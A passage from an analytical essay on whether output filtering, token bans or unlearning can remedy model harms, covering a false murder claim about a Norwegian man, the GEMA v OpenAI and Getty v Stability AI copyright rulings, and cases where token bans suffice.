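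Unlearning isn't an obvious remedy for the Norwegian man either. It needs a forget set, and probably no document in the training data accused him of murder. The model seems to have assembled the story from unrelated material. Shankar and colleagues point out that invented claims have no particular training example to remove. Filtering the training data has the same weakness. ROCR's method of redirecting a name to another person would replace one set of false statements about him with another.

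Blocking the name may therefore be the quickest way to stop the harm while the company looks for a real correction. The company should then tell him that it has blocked his name, and should not claim to have deleted the story.

### Does a model contain a copy?

Copyright law raises the similar question of whether a model contains a copy of a work, and courts in Munich and London gave apparently opposite answers in November 2025. If a model does contain a copy, the model's owner may be breaking the law even if nobody ever sees the text, and blocking the text at the output would not remove the copy.

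#### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, and switched off web search in the custom versions they used. It replied with versions of the lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court compared these answers with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised the songs.

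OpenAI argued that nobody could point to a record in the model that embodied the lyrics, because training only adjusts the parameters. According to a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found it irrelevant that the model stores works as probability values instead of plain copies, since someone can retrieve the lyrics from the parameters.

LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) contains separate orders for the model and its output. One forbids OpenAI from copying the lyrics in its language models, as it had done in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The other forbids it from reproducing them in the chatbot's answers, in whole, in part or in adapted form. Each violation can cost OpenAI up to €250,000.

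A string ban on the exact lyrics would satisfy neither order, because it would miss the adapted versions and leave the parameters unchanged. GEMA's lawyers had stressed that the step which picks tokens comes after the model and isn't part of it, and the same distinction separates a token ban from a change to the weights. A filter would make it harder for a rights holder to show that the model had memorised a song, but on the court's reasoning the model would still contain a copy.

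Suppression may be enough against a user who tries to extract copyrighted text, but it doesn't address a court's objection to the copy in the model. Shankar and colleagues' view that suppression is enough for copyrighted text therefore applies at most to extraction.

It is unclear how OpenAI could comply with the order about the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but still held the provider responsible. The law firm suggests combining filters, licences and retraining for future versions. Only a licence or a model without the lyrics would deal with the copy of them inside the model. OpenAI had told the court that such an order would force it to stop operating in Germany.

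#### Getty v Stability AI

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty Images, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the model's training because the training lacked a link to the UK. It still argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but held that a model doesn't count as one if it has never stored or reproduced the protected works.

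The British ruling was partly a finding about the evidence, according to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026). Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* adds that Getty acknowledged that the weights don't store the training images. But in Munich, the model had produced the lyrics in response to simple questions. The courts also applied different laws. The two rulings are therefore compatible on the facts, and a British court might decide differently about a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics.

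Blocking settled one part of the London case. Getty dropped its claim about particular outputs after Stability AI had blocked the prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Suppression can be enough when a dispute is only about what a system shows its users.

#### Appeals and later rulings

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, as the law firm MME (2026) reported, and the case went to Munich's Higher Regional Court. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

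LG München I (2026) ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026 over six pieces of music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorisation in a model as copying. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail and still counts as a copy. The Freelance says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling. That is a fair reading of the legal reasoning, but the London judge had found nothing in the weights to decompress. When the German news report *KI-Urteil* (2026) appeared, the Suno ruling wasn't final either, and the OpenAI appeal was still pending.

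Outputs are likely to remain a concern however these appeals are decided. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. Under that view, a provider would need good output filters even if courts decided that the model itself contains no copy.

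### When a token ban is enough

A token ban is enough when the unwanted thing is the string itself. Output format is the clearest case. If another program has to read a model's answer as JSON, a misplaced bracket is an error regardless of what the answer means. Blocking every token that would break the format prevents such errors, although the answer may still be cut off before the JSON is complete. The restriction can also make the model's reasoning worse, so it helps to let the model write an unrestricted draft before it produces the JSON.

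Token suppression also works well for enforcing house style. An editor who is tired of "suddenly" or "tapestry" doesn't mind if the model uses a synonym, and would usually prefer it, whereas a synonym would be a leak if the aim were to protect a secret. An occasional miss also does little harm, so a soft ban is often enough.

A fixed list of slurs needs more care, because one missed spelling can matter. Glukhov and colleagues use such a list as their example of a rule that a program can check. A token ban alone may let a slur through as a series of smaller tokens, so the developer should also search the finished text for every spelling on the list. The company can then promise that its chatbot won't print those words, but not that it won't insult anyone.
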